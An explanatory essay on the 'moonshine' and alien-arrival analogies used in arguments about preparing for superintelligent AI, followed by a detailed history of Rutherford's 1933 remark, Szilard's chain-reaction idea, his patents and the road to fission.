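# The nuclear chain reaction and the alien arrival as analogies for preparing for advanced AI

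## The two stories and the talks they come from

Two short comparisons recur in speeches and articles about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), one from the history of nuclear physics and the other a thought experiment about extraterrestrials. Speakers use both to argue that people should prepare for very capable AI long before anyone has built it. Most versions trace back to Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig and has warned publicly about the dangers of AI since 2013.

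The moonshine story, as Russell tells it in *Human Compatible* (2019), takes place in September 1933. Physicists had long known that atomic nuclei store immense energy, but most of them thought that nobody could ever tap it. On 11 September Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester and dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a lesser-known Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next morning at breakfast in his London hotel. He went out for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, a process in which neutrons from one nuclear reaction set off further reactions. How closely this account fits the records of 1933 is a separate question.

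In the alien notice, a far more advanced civilisation sends humanity a message saying that it will reach Earth in some decades, or thirty to fifty years in Russell's first version. The speaker asks the audience to imagine how people would react, then says that researchers have been forecasting machines smarter than people on a similar timescale, and the world has carried on as usual. In the best-known version, humanity responds to the aliens with an automatic out-of-office reply.

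Both stories are about the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning an AI system that far exceeds people at practically all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Web Summit's *Godfather of AI*, describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. Russell writes of machines that far exceed the human capacity for making decisions in the real world. The differences between these wordings matter little to the two stories. It is more important to distinguish superintelligent AI from human-level AI, which might come years earlier, because people who argue about dates often have different events in mind.

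A timeline is an estimate of when a technology will arrive. A good one spreads probability over many years instead of naming a single date. It might give a 10% chance within a decade and a 50% chance within thirty years. Lead time is how long it takes to prepare for something. You can't infer one from the other. A technology that is forty years away could need five years of preparation or sixty.

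### How the two arguments work

Both stories are arguments from analogy. Someone who argues this way starts from a known case, points to features that a new case shares with it, and concludes that the new case probably shares some further feature too. The conclusion can be false even when every premise is true, and the strength of the argument depends on whether the shared features are relevant to the further one. A builder who has seen a house on clay soil crack in a dry summer has reason to expect cracks in the house next door if it stands on the same soil, but not because both houses have green front doors. A relevant difference between the cases, called a disanalogy, weakens the argument. For example, the house next door might have foundations twice as deep, which would make cracks less likely.

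The moonshine story compares nuclear energy in 1933 with superintelligent AI now. In both cases, no known law of physics forbids the goal, but eminent specialists say that nobody will reach it. The teller concludes that we shouldn't rely on a specialist's confident "never" about AI, since it proved unreliable about nuclear energy. This answers the objection that superintelligent AI will never happen, or not for centuries. The argument also depends heavily on a similarity that tellers seldom spell out. Physics in 1933 lacked an idea, which one person could come up with on a walk, unlike twenty years of engineering. The story therefore applies to AI only to the extent that progress in AI also depends on new ideas.

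The alien arrival is hypothetical, so listeners have to use their own judgement about what people would do, or ought to do, if it were announced. It resembles the arrival of superintelligent AI in the newcomers' superior intelligence, the wait of some decades and the size of the consequences. Anyone who thinks that preparation should begin on the day the message comes should think the same about superintelligent AI. The teller can answer the objection that it is too early to act without disputing the sceptic's date, by granting that superintelligent AI is fifty years away and asking how many of those years should pass before anyone starts preparing.

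The moonshine story is about timelines and the alien notice is about lead time, and a person may need only one of these answers. Someone who expects superintelligent AI in 2080 and sees no hurry doesn't disagree with Szilard, so only the argument about lead time applies to them. The two stories also fit together poorly, which tellers rarely mention, because the alien notice depends on a date and the usual moral of the moonshine story is that nobody can supply one.

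### Tellings from 2013 to 2019

Russell first tried out the aliens in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, before an audience of mostly retired non-scientists. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies, through an asteroid impact, a climate catastrophe or a pandemic.
2. Everyone lives forever, thanks to a medical solution to ageing.
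3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

He chose the fifth, superintelligent AI, because it would help people avoid the physical catastrophes and reach immortality and the stars, if those are possible. The alien analogy grew out of this list. Russell told the audience that superintelligent AI resembles the fourth candidate in many ways, but is much more likely and gives people some say in what happens. He then asked them to imagine being told that aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said "pandemonium" would not begin to describe the reaction, whereas "underwhelming" began to describe the response to AI. This account comes from *Human Compatible*, which Russell published six years later. It is good evidence for the setting and the period of notice, but weaker evidence for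 his exact words.

The comparison reached the press within half a year. In April 2014, Russell and three physicists wrote a piece prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which an AI professor's mind moves into a supercomputer and outruns human abilities. Russell dates the *Huffington Post* version to 19 April. In the *Independent*'s version, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) imagine a message that reads "We'll arrive in a few decades", and ask whether humanity would just reply "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". The period of notice had become vaguer, and humanity's reply was new and turned out to be the lasting addition. They conceded that people probably would not reply like that, but said it was more or less what was happening with AI. They also said that little serious research into the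 risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named.

The moonshine story came into the debate in November 2014, against a different opponent, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge, Lanier (2014) had argued that talk of machines taking over the world was a kind of religion that damaged the engineering it was supposed to describe. Edge's editor invited comments of up to 500 words. The contributors included Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

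In an essay of the same week, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. Recent progress in machine learning, he wrote, let a program sort pictures of cats from other pictures without knowing what a cat is, and gave it no goals of its own. He thought more computing power alone would not change this. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and they succeeded more because of mathematics than because of faster computers. He expected an AI able to outwit people to require much harder advances and to take "most likely, centuries". Brooks also cited a study of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than laymen and that predictions strongly tended to place the event fifteen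 to twenty-five years ahead. He took this to show that nobody knows when it will happen. That is a fair reading, but it casts as much doubt on his own estimate of centuries as on predictions of decades.

Russell's comment *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) opens in March 1939 with Szilard, who has just demonstrated fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium, and goes home with little doubt that the world "was headed for grief". Russell then goes back to 1933. Following the historian Richard Rhodes, he writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction on 12 September while crossing a road beside Russell Square, the day after Rutherford dismissed such hopes as "the merest moonshine". He concludes that the time between an authority calling something impossible and the insight that proves the authority wrong may sometimes be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but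 in hours". Russell added that none of this proved AI would be the end of the world, and that he needed only a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. The story supports this limited claim well, because it gives one case in which "centuries", which Brooks had offered as a reason to relax, would have been wrong.

Sam Harris (2016), a neuroscientist and philosopher, brought the alien analogy to a far larger audience in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TEDSummit talk from June 2016 with about 6.2 million views on TED's site. According to the transcript, he credited Russell and gave the message as "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." He used a single figure instead of the earlier range, and it was one the sceptics themselves used. Harris had just complained that AI researchers reassure the public by saying that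 superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, and had quoted one who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He replied that the date settles nothing because, as he said twice, nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building such a machine safely. He then showed a picture of fifty years divided into months and marked off how long the iPhone and *The Simpsons* had been around.

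The alien notice treats the visitors' arrival as certain, so it persuades only people who already accept that superintelligent AI is coming. Harris also gave sceptics three assumptions to attack: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human beings are not near the peak of possible intelligence. If all three hold, he argued, the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress will eventually lead to superintelligent AI. A listener who rejects one of them can dismiss the alien analogy.

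The moonshine story came up again in November 2016, in a dispute over survey data. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had asked fellow specialists when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result as a refutation of Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had raised the alarm. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *MIT Technology Review* with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years" himself, but was still worried. In Bostrom's own surveys, more than half of the researchers also thought it would take more than 25 years to reach an even chance of human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, one should ignore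 climate change too.

Near the end of the article, Dafoe and Russell give two nuclear examples. They use Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, to suggest that it is unwise to say a powerful technology carries no risk. They use Rutherford to suggest that it is unwise to say one will never come to fruition, since Szilard invented the chain reaction "less than 24 hours later" and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. The second example fits the dispute poorly because Etzioni's objection was about lead time. He had said that superintelligence was too far off to worry about, and Dafoe and Russell themselves remark that his data could have carried the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI inevitable. If so, at most a quarter of the sample deserved the comparison with Rutherford. The climate comparison answered Etzioni's point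 more directly, and the alien analogy would have too.

*Human Compatible* tells both stories in its first eight pages. The alien notice, which Russell had already made into a slide for a talk, appears as an email exchange with the subject line "Contact". The aliens write "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and an automatic message replies "Humanity is currently out of the office" and promises a response on returning. In the caption, Russell writes that this is probably not the exchange that would follow first contact. The contrast with AI works only if the reader agrees that people would respond energetically to a real message. A profile of Russell in TIME opens with the same exchange and adds that he spent the first half of his career hastening the aliens' arrival.

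Russell told a stronger version of the moonshine story in 2019 than in 2014. In the 2014 Edge comment, Szilard has an idea while crossing a road. In the 2019 book, he reads the newspaper, goes for a walk and invents the chain reaction, and the problem of releasing nuclear energy goes "from impossible to essentially solved" in under a day. This is a much larger claim, because someone can have the idea of a chain reaction without knowing how to produce one. Russell also draws a larger moral, that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", above all when the future of the species is at stake. He compares colleagues who deny that AI can ever succeed to a bus driver who steers towards a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. But he writes on the previous page that superhuman machines will require several breakthroughs, and he thinks success is quite unlikely within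 the next few years.

### Tellings since 2024

In July 2024, Russell used the alien story to make a different point. He told a meeting of AI safety researchers that the phrase "making AI safe" was a trap. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) compares people who think this way to someone who watches an alien spaceship land and then has to make whatever is inside it safe for humanity. "Good luck with that," he adds. This version no longer includes advance notice or a wait, and he uses it to answer the objection that engineers can build the system first and attend to safety afterwards. He wanted systems that are safe by construction, on the model of aviation and nuclear power. The transcript of the talk does not include the moonshine story.

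Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work behind today's neural networks and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, has a version in which people spot an alien invasion fleet through a telescope instead of receiving a message. In the notes to an episode of *Keen On America*, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, the interviewer, keenon, paraphrases Hinton as saying that people should be as concerned about AI as they would be about such a fleet. The notes also give an estimate of five to twenty years until superintelligence, well under Russell's thirty to fifty.

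Hinton's image shortens the wait and also makes the aliens hostile, since they come as an invasion fleet. Russell's aliens are superior, but he leaves their intentions open. In those notes, Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he explains the figure as a way of saying that nobody has a clue. A fleet with a one-in-five chance of being hostile would match his opinion better and would still be alarming. But Hinton also keeps insisting on a point missing from Russell's email, that people are making these beings themselves.

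Hinton does not always use the image of the alien fleet. At a July 2025 session titled *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared present AI systems to a cute tiger cub whose owner had better think about what happens when it grows up. He put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 percent over twenty years and called the number a gut feeling. According to the abstract of *Living with Alien Beings*, his lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he would also speculate on why the public is not more scared. Russell raised the same question at Dulwich. Hinton suggests that the explanation is partly philosophical, because people believe, wrongly in his view, that language models merely parrot text and cannot have experiences or real desires.

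Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligent AI, tell Szilard's story in their online material without mentioning Rutherford. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, the sceptic is Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor. Szilard takes his idea to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who takes it to Fermi, and Fermi answers "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi says he means a remote possibility, and when asked again he says 10 percent. Rabi objects that 10 percent is hardly remote if people may die of it, and Fermi reconsiders.

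This version unfolds gradually. Fermi stays doubtful almost until the day his own reactor runs, but he changes what he does long before that, and Yudkowsky and Soares give him credit for it. They conclude that people can sometimes see that a technology is possible, and so know before everyone else that drastic change is coming, and that even a great expert's first intuitions about such change are unreliable. They expressly reject the idea that every remote possibility deserves worry if it might be fatal. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the moonshine story to show that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use Szilard on the same street corner to show that a person can sometimes see one coming. The two readings are compatible, since Szilard foresaw what Rutherford did not. But they imply very different advice for a government, because the second is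 useful only to someone who can identify people like Szilard in advance.

By 2026, the nuclear example that reporters took from Russell was usually Chernobyl or the related reactor safety rules. In New Delhi in February, he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company had said to him in private that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", since that would get governments to regulate. Some months later, he repeated the anecdote to Nils Gilman in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. When Gilman asked what such a disaster might look like, Russell suggested an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks. For scale, he said that Chernobyl killed about four thousand people and cost about a trillion of today's dollars, while COVID killed twenty million and cost sixteen trillion. Gilman concludes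 that the industry's leadership as a whole has accepted that a catastrophe is necessary. The anecdote doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it is a second-hand account of one unnamed executive's opinion.

Russell made similar arguments at other appearances that year. At a conference in Munich in January, according to The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he said that society accepts a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, whereas some chief executives put the actual risk near one in ten, which is ten million times too high. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he gave the limit for European reactors as one in 10 million a year and said that AI is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That multiple fits only the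 stricter limit from Munich. Measured against one in 10 million, risks of 10 to 70 percent are one to seven million times too high, and the comparison is still between a yearly figure and one with no stated period. In September, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that people can no more picture how a superintelligence might end them than chimpanzees can picture nuclear weapons. He also reused the cliff from *Human Compatible*, saying that slowing AI down was like driving towards it at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and that he wanted a barrier across the road that opens only for systems with proven safety properties.

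Neither older story appears in any of these 2026 accounts. This is limited evidence that Russell has stopped telling them, because journalists selected the material from longer conversations, and he may well have told both stories to the same people. But the shift makes sense because the examples serve different purposes. The 2016 article used Chernobyl, alongside Rutherford, to show that powerful technologies carry risks. Ten years later, Russell cites it to explain what it would take to make governments act, which neither older story addresses. Few people he now argues with say advanced AI is "centuries" away. The out-of-office reply in the alien story also no longer describes the official response very well. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun to discuss a regime for AI like the one for new medicines, a conversation he thought would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

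Hinton has begun using the Chernobyl analogy while still using the alien one. On 7 November 2026, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton thinks an AI catastrophe of that kind is only a matter of time. Two weeks later he spoke to Channel 4 News, and Kennedy (2026) put his warning that people are creating "alien beings" directly beneath the headline *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

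## What Rutherford said and what Szilard thought of in 1933

### Rutherford's words

Rutherford spoke at Leicester on 11 September 1933 about transmutation, the conversion of one chemical element into another by changing its nucleus. He reviewed 25 years of experiments, many of them his own, and also remarked on atomic power. Reporters and a later biographer gave versions of the remark that differ in wording and in how much he ruled out.

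*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the passage from *The Times* of 12 September 1933. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fire protons, the positively charged particles in every nucleus, at other atoms. He granted that a single collision might release far more energy than the proton had brought in, but he said that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy this way. Anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms, he said, was talking moonshine. The *New York Times* reported a narrower claim on its front page the same day. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, quotes that report, in which Rutherford called it moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

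The quotation site Today in Science History gives a more colourful version, in which the energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing". It credits this to *The Times* but also cites the *New York Herald Tribune*. The wording doesn't match the *Times* passage quoted on Backreaction, so it more likely came from the *Herald Tribune*.

By 13 September a wire report had reached New Zealand, where local papers ran it under different headlines: "Ideas prove moonshine" in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), "A theory exploded" in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) and "Scientists' hopes blasted" in the Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The report said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine, which misrepresented Rutherford's judgement of a method as a laboratory finding. It also said that the atom split into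 at least eighty constituents, when Rutherford had probably said that chemists knew some eighty elements.

The phrase "the merest moonshine", which Russell quoted in 2014, comes from the summary of the discussion in *Nature* on 16 September. It is the summariser's paraphrase and may not be Rutherford's wording. The strongest version of the remark appeared last, in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, and doesn't contain the word "moonshine". Eve has Rutherford say that physicists cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

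These versions can all be roughly right, since Rutherford may have said that the present method was hopeless and added that he expected no better one. But people tell the moonshine story as a warning against experts who say "never", and only Eve's version includes the word "ever", softened by "I believe" and "not likely". The version in the *New York Times* that morning was a statement about 1933.

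### Why protons could not supply power

Rutherford's reason was arithmetic. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at his Cambridge laboratory, had built a machine that used a high voltage to drive protons into a lithium target. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei, also called alpha particles, which flew apart with about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains by crossing one volt. A proton that had crossed a million volts therefore brought in 1 MeV, and a successful hit released about seventeen times as much.

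Only one proton in a hundred million hit, though, according to Badash and colleagues' account of a lecture Rutherford gave in 1936. For each hit, which released 17 MeV, the machine used 100 million MeV to accelerate a hundred million protons, about six million times the energy released. At lower voltages each proton took less energy, and a 20,000-volt proton that hit lithium still released 17 MeV, but far fewer protons hit. Even if the rate had stayed at one in a hundred million, the machine at 20,000 volts would have used more than a hundred thousand times the energy it released.

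The protons missed because a nucleus is tiny compared with its atom and its positive charge repels them. Most of them lost their energy to electrons. The Backreaction post compares the scheme to making antimatter at a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel.

American scientists immediately gave the Associated Press their opinions, and not all of them agreed with Rutherford. Isidor Rabi, who would carry Szilard's warning to Fermi in 1939, accepted the technical limits, as did two chemists. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of ultimate success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". To get out as much energy as he put into million-volt protons, he would have needed one in seventeen to hit, about a six-million-fold improvement. H. H. Sheldon, a physicist at New York University, refused to believe that the discovery of new fundamental principles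 had ended. His reasoning proved correct, because nobody ever got net energy from the proton method and a new principle made it unnecessary.

Europhysics News (2011) makes much the same point, that the remark is true of a single reaction but not of a chain reaction. Rutherford's speech already included one ingredient of the chain, the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. The neutron is about as heavy as the proton but has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. The *Nature* summary of the Leicester discussion calls the neutron a very powerful weapon of research a few sentences before the moonshine remark.

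### Whether Rutherford meant it

The historian John Jenkin argues in *Physics in Perspective* that Rutherford knew more than he admitted. In a passage quoted by Backreaction, he says Rutherford's later denials followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a dreadful new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford saw the danger and hid it, so the moonshine story doesn't support its usual moral that experts lack imagination.

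Rutherford did think about the possibility of releasing atomic energy. In 1903 he joked to a colleague that the right detonator might start a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter and turn the globe into helium. In his 1904 textbook he wrote more soberly that controlling the rate of radioactive decay would yield enormous energy from a little matter. In February 1916, during the First World War, he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* makes the same point against those who accuse him of lacking foresight, and adds that he understood the atom's reserves of energy better than anyone.

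The most suggestive evidence is a conversation at a Royal Society party in about 1930, when Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformation might someday matter to the country's defence. The story did not appear in print until 1961. Its author had checked it with Hankey, who took the remark seriously, but Badash and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether Rutherford had an intuition or was making small talk.

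None of this shows a policy of concealment, and some of the evidence suggests there wasn't one. In a private letter of January 1922, Rutherford told his old friend Arthur Smithells not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". He wrote that he slept soundly at night. He had no obvious reason to deceive Smithells. He also doubted atomic power in public for many years, including in lectures in 1914 and 1923. In 1923, *Pictures Electrons Speeding in Atom* (New York Times, 1923) reported in a headline that he saw no prospect of it.

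Rutherford's lecture of January 1936 is even harder to reconcile with Jenkin's view. He explained that slow neutrons were extraordinarily good at transforming nuclei and opened up "new possibilities", if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. A chain reaction does almost exactly that, and *Nature* printed his remarks. He is unlikely to have made them publicly if he wanted to keep others from pursuing the idea. More likely, he took the long-term possibility seriously, thought it remote, and disliked newspaper stories about boundless energy.

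### When Szilard had the idea

The people who have argued over the date of Szilard's walk rely on what he said decades later, not on a dated note. He tells the story in *Reminiscences* (1968), in interviews that his wife taped and helped to edit after his death. He recalls being in London "about the time of the British Association meeting in September 1933", reading in the newspapers what Rutherford had said, and pondering it as he walked the streets. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As it turned green and he crossed, he thought of an element that would emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one.

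The printed text dates the meeting more precisely than the tape does. In the archived transcript, Szilard says that the meeting "must have been August or September or October 1933". The editors, who described their changes as the minimum needed to turn speech into writing, replaced his guess with the correct month. In another archived draft, he describes strolling through London in the autumn of 1933 and pondering Rutherford's statement. Neither account gives the day of the walk or how long after reading the newspaper he took it.

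The exact date of Szilard's walk comes from Richard Rhodes, who opens *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* with Szilard at the kerb on the morning of Tuesday 12 September, after a night with a trace of rain. The weather makes the scene vivid, but it doesn't show that Szilard crossed the road that day. Later writers have repeated the date as fact. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, largely a summary of Rhodes, keeps the date but moves the walk to the afternoon.

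The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, prefers early October as the date of Szilard's idea. She says he told the story in two ways. In one, he has the idea as soon as he reads *The Times*; in the other, it comes to him after weeks of fretting in his hotel room and on the streets. She finds the second more plausible, partly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him from attending the lecture, but she calls her choice "surmise". The cold is weak evidence because people with colds do go out, though it makes a long walk on the morning after the speech a little less likely.

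According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard at some point went to Cambridge and proposed a different chain reaction to Rutherford. It used no neutrons. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford was so annoyed that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been thrown out of the office. Badash and colleagues suggest that this rebuff may have led Szilard to turn from charged particles to neutrons. If they have the order right, he can't have thought of the neutron chain on 12 September. But they give no date for the visit, and in Szilard's own account nothing happens between his reading the newspaper and the walk.

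Szilard certainly had the idea by 12 March 1934, when he filed the first of several patent applications, and he consistently remembered having it in the autumn of 1933. It could have come to him the day after Rutherford spoke or several weeks later. Russell's description of the gap as hours is correct only if it was the next day. His answer to Brooks hardly depends on the date, because even a few weeks is far less than "centuries".

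### How a chain reaction grows or dies

Rutherford's machine had to use energy to fire every proton, including the ones that missed. In a chain reaction, the reactions themselves supply the next round of projectiles. Whether this works depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes.

Suppose one reaction starts the chain. It causes k reactions in the next generation, those cause k² in the one after that, and the nth generation after the first has kⁿ. If k is below 1, the generations shrink, and the chain stops after a total of 1/(1 − k) reactions, counting the first. If k is 0.9, that total is ten. If k is above 1, the generations grow for as long as the fuel lasts and stays together.

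| k | What follows from one starting reaction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 10 reactions in all |
| 0.99 | About 100 reactions in all |
| 1 | One reaction per generation, indefinitely |
| 1.1 | A kilogram of uranium-235 after about 565 generations |
| 2 | A kilogram of uranium-235 after about 80 generations |

The last row is easy to check. A kilogram of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that fissions readily, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. With k = 2, the starting reaction and the eighty generations after it add up to 2⁸¹ − 1, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ reactions. In a bomb each generation takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second. A kilogram that fissions completely releases about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT. The last ten generations release 99.9% of that energy, so a bomb that blows itself apart slightly too early wastes most of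 its fuel.

k is the product of two measurable quantities: the number of neutrons that a fission releases, about 2.5 on average for uranium, and the fraction of those neutrons that cause another fission. For k to reach 1, 40% of the neutrons must do so. The rest escape through the surface or are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that don't split. Size helps because a lump twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. This is why Szilard specified a "sufficiently large mass", and why there is a critical size below which the chain always dies out.

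The same arithmetic explains why Rutherford lost his temper. In the Cockcroft–Walton experiment k was zero, because a split lithium nucleus yields alpha particles and no new protons. Szilard's scheme would have used those alpha particles to free more protons. But only one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, and each hit yielded two alpha particles, so k could not have been more than about two in a hundred million even if every alpha particle had freed a proton. The neutron made a k above 1 conceivable because nuclei do not repel it.

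The Soviet theorist Lev Landau also saw this. In 1934 somebody asked him if atomic power was just a fantasy. He thought it probably was as long as physicists relied on charged particles, but said that "one is all set" once somebody finds a reaction that a neutron starts and that releases further neutrons. Szilard differed from Landau mainly in setting out to find such a reaction.

### What Szilard lacked

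In the autumn of 1933, Szilard knew that a chain reaction would need an element that released more neutrons when a neutron split its nucleus, but he didn't know whether such an element existed. He later admitted that he didn't see how to find it or what experiments to do. No one had split a nucleus this way, and he had no particular reason to think it was possible.

His first candidate was beryllium, a light metal. By the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two alpha particles (helium nuclei) and one neutron it could break into, so breaking it up would release the difference as energy. Szilard found it odd that beryllium didn't fall apart by itself, and supposed that a neutron might have to "tickle" it first. But the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. The correct mass shows that beryllium is stable, and that knocking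 a neutron out of it takes about 1.7 MeV instead of releasing energy.

British patent 630,726, which grew out of Szilard's 1934 applications, shows how far he was from a working device. The historian Alex Wellerstein has gone through it reaction by reaction. Szilard's main example, which he calls a doublet chain, alternates between carbon and beryllium. A carbon-12 nucleus absorbs a particle made of two neutrons and emits a single neutron. A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs that neutron and emits another two-neutron particle, which the next carbon nucleus absorbs. Each cycle would release about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of the energy from one fission.

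Nobody had observed a double neutron. Even if such particles had been available, each round trip would use up one and produce one, so k would be 1 at best and would fall below 1 as soon as a single particle escaped. Szilard also mentioned a branching reaction, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two single ones. The number of neutrons could in principle double at every step, but this is the reaction that consumes 1.7 MeV each time. In the complete specification of April 1935, he moved further from the correct mechanism. He proposed particles made of four neutrons and held that a chain had to involve neutrons of two different masses, whereas fission needs only ordinary neutrons.

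Szilard had been closer to the truth a year earlier. A passage in his March 1934 application describes "pure neutron chains", which use only ordinary neutrons and need an element whose nucleus can break into parts and release energy. He named uranium and thorium as examples because they emit alpha particles, but this shows only that a nucleus has energy to release, not that a neutron will split it. The passage is missing from the patent that the government published in 1949, which Szilard had assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

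Wellerstein concludes that a physicist of 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed all this as too speculative, and that calling Szilard "something of a crank" before the discovery of fission wouldn't have been wrong. In his view, the patent describes neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor. But he credits Szilard with being prepared, because when the discovery of fission supplied what his idea had lacked, Szilard had already thought through what to do with it.

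A commenter called Gene, who had once tried to get the patent's official file from the British government, replied that Wellerstein undervalues the patent. Gene argued that multiple neutrons were respectable speculation, since Rutherford himself had suggested them in 1920. He added that inventors draft patents broadly on purpose, so some of what looks like confusion may be good drafting. He noted that Szilard named beryllium, bromine and uranium as candidates, and that uranium was correct. He attributed the error in the helium mass to the people who had measured it. Szilard also wrote that above a critical thickness "I can produce an explosion", which Gene considers a fair description of a bomb. Wellerstein answered that Gene was using hindsight to pick out the correct pieces and excuse the rest, and that uranium was on the list by coincidence.

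Wellerstein's judgement of the design is better supported, since an engineer who followed the patent in 1935 would have built something that didn't work. Gene is more convincing about Szilard's contemporaries. He points out that they hadn't read the applications, so the flaws in the details can't have put them off, and he thinks they didn't believe atomic energy was possible. The patent's lasting contribution was its general theory. Szilard said in 1957 that he had worked out the concept of a critical size in the 1934 application, and the concept applies to any element that releases enough neutrons.

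### From the idea to the bomb

After Szilard had his idea, it took more than five years to find the right element, a delay that matters to anyone who bases a forecast on the story. The chemists who found it were looking for something else. Szilard had hoped that beryllium or indium would work, but both failed. Fermi's team then built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite before one sustained a chain reaction. Russell's 2019 account nevertheless describes the problem as all but solved within a day. The American Nuclear Society article goes further and wrongly claims that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in December 1942.

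- **March 1934.** Szilard files his first application. In the same month Fermi, in Rome, reports that neutrons can make stable elements radioactive. His group goes on to bombard uranium and splits some of the nuclei without realising it. The physicists think that they have made elements heavier than uranium, and most of their colleagues believe them for four years.
- **September 1934.** The German chemist Ida Noddack objects that Fermi hasn't excluded the possibility that the uranium nucleus breaks into several large pieces. She does no experiment to test it, and neither does anyone else.
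- **December 1938.** Szilard has now ruled out indium, and on 21 December he writes to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that what they had taken for radium in neutron-bombarded uranium is barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. At Christmas Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch work out that the nucleus has split in two, and that each fission releases about 200 MeV.
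- **January 1939.** Frisch confirms fission with a physical experiment on 13 January. Szilard, who is now in New York, cables the Admiralty on 26 January and asks it to disregard his letter.
- **March and April 1939.** Groups in Paris and New York, one of them Szilard and Walter Zinn, establish that fission releases neutrons. Their estimates of the average run from 2 to 3.5 per fission. A chain reaction in uranium now looks possible, though natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting.
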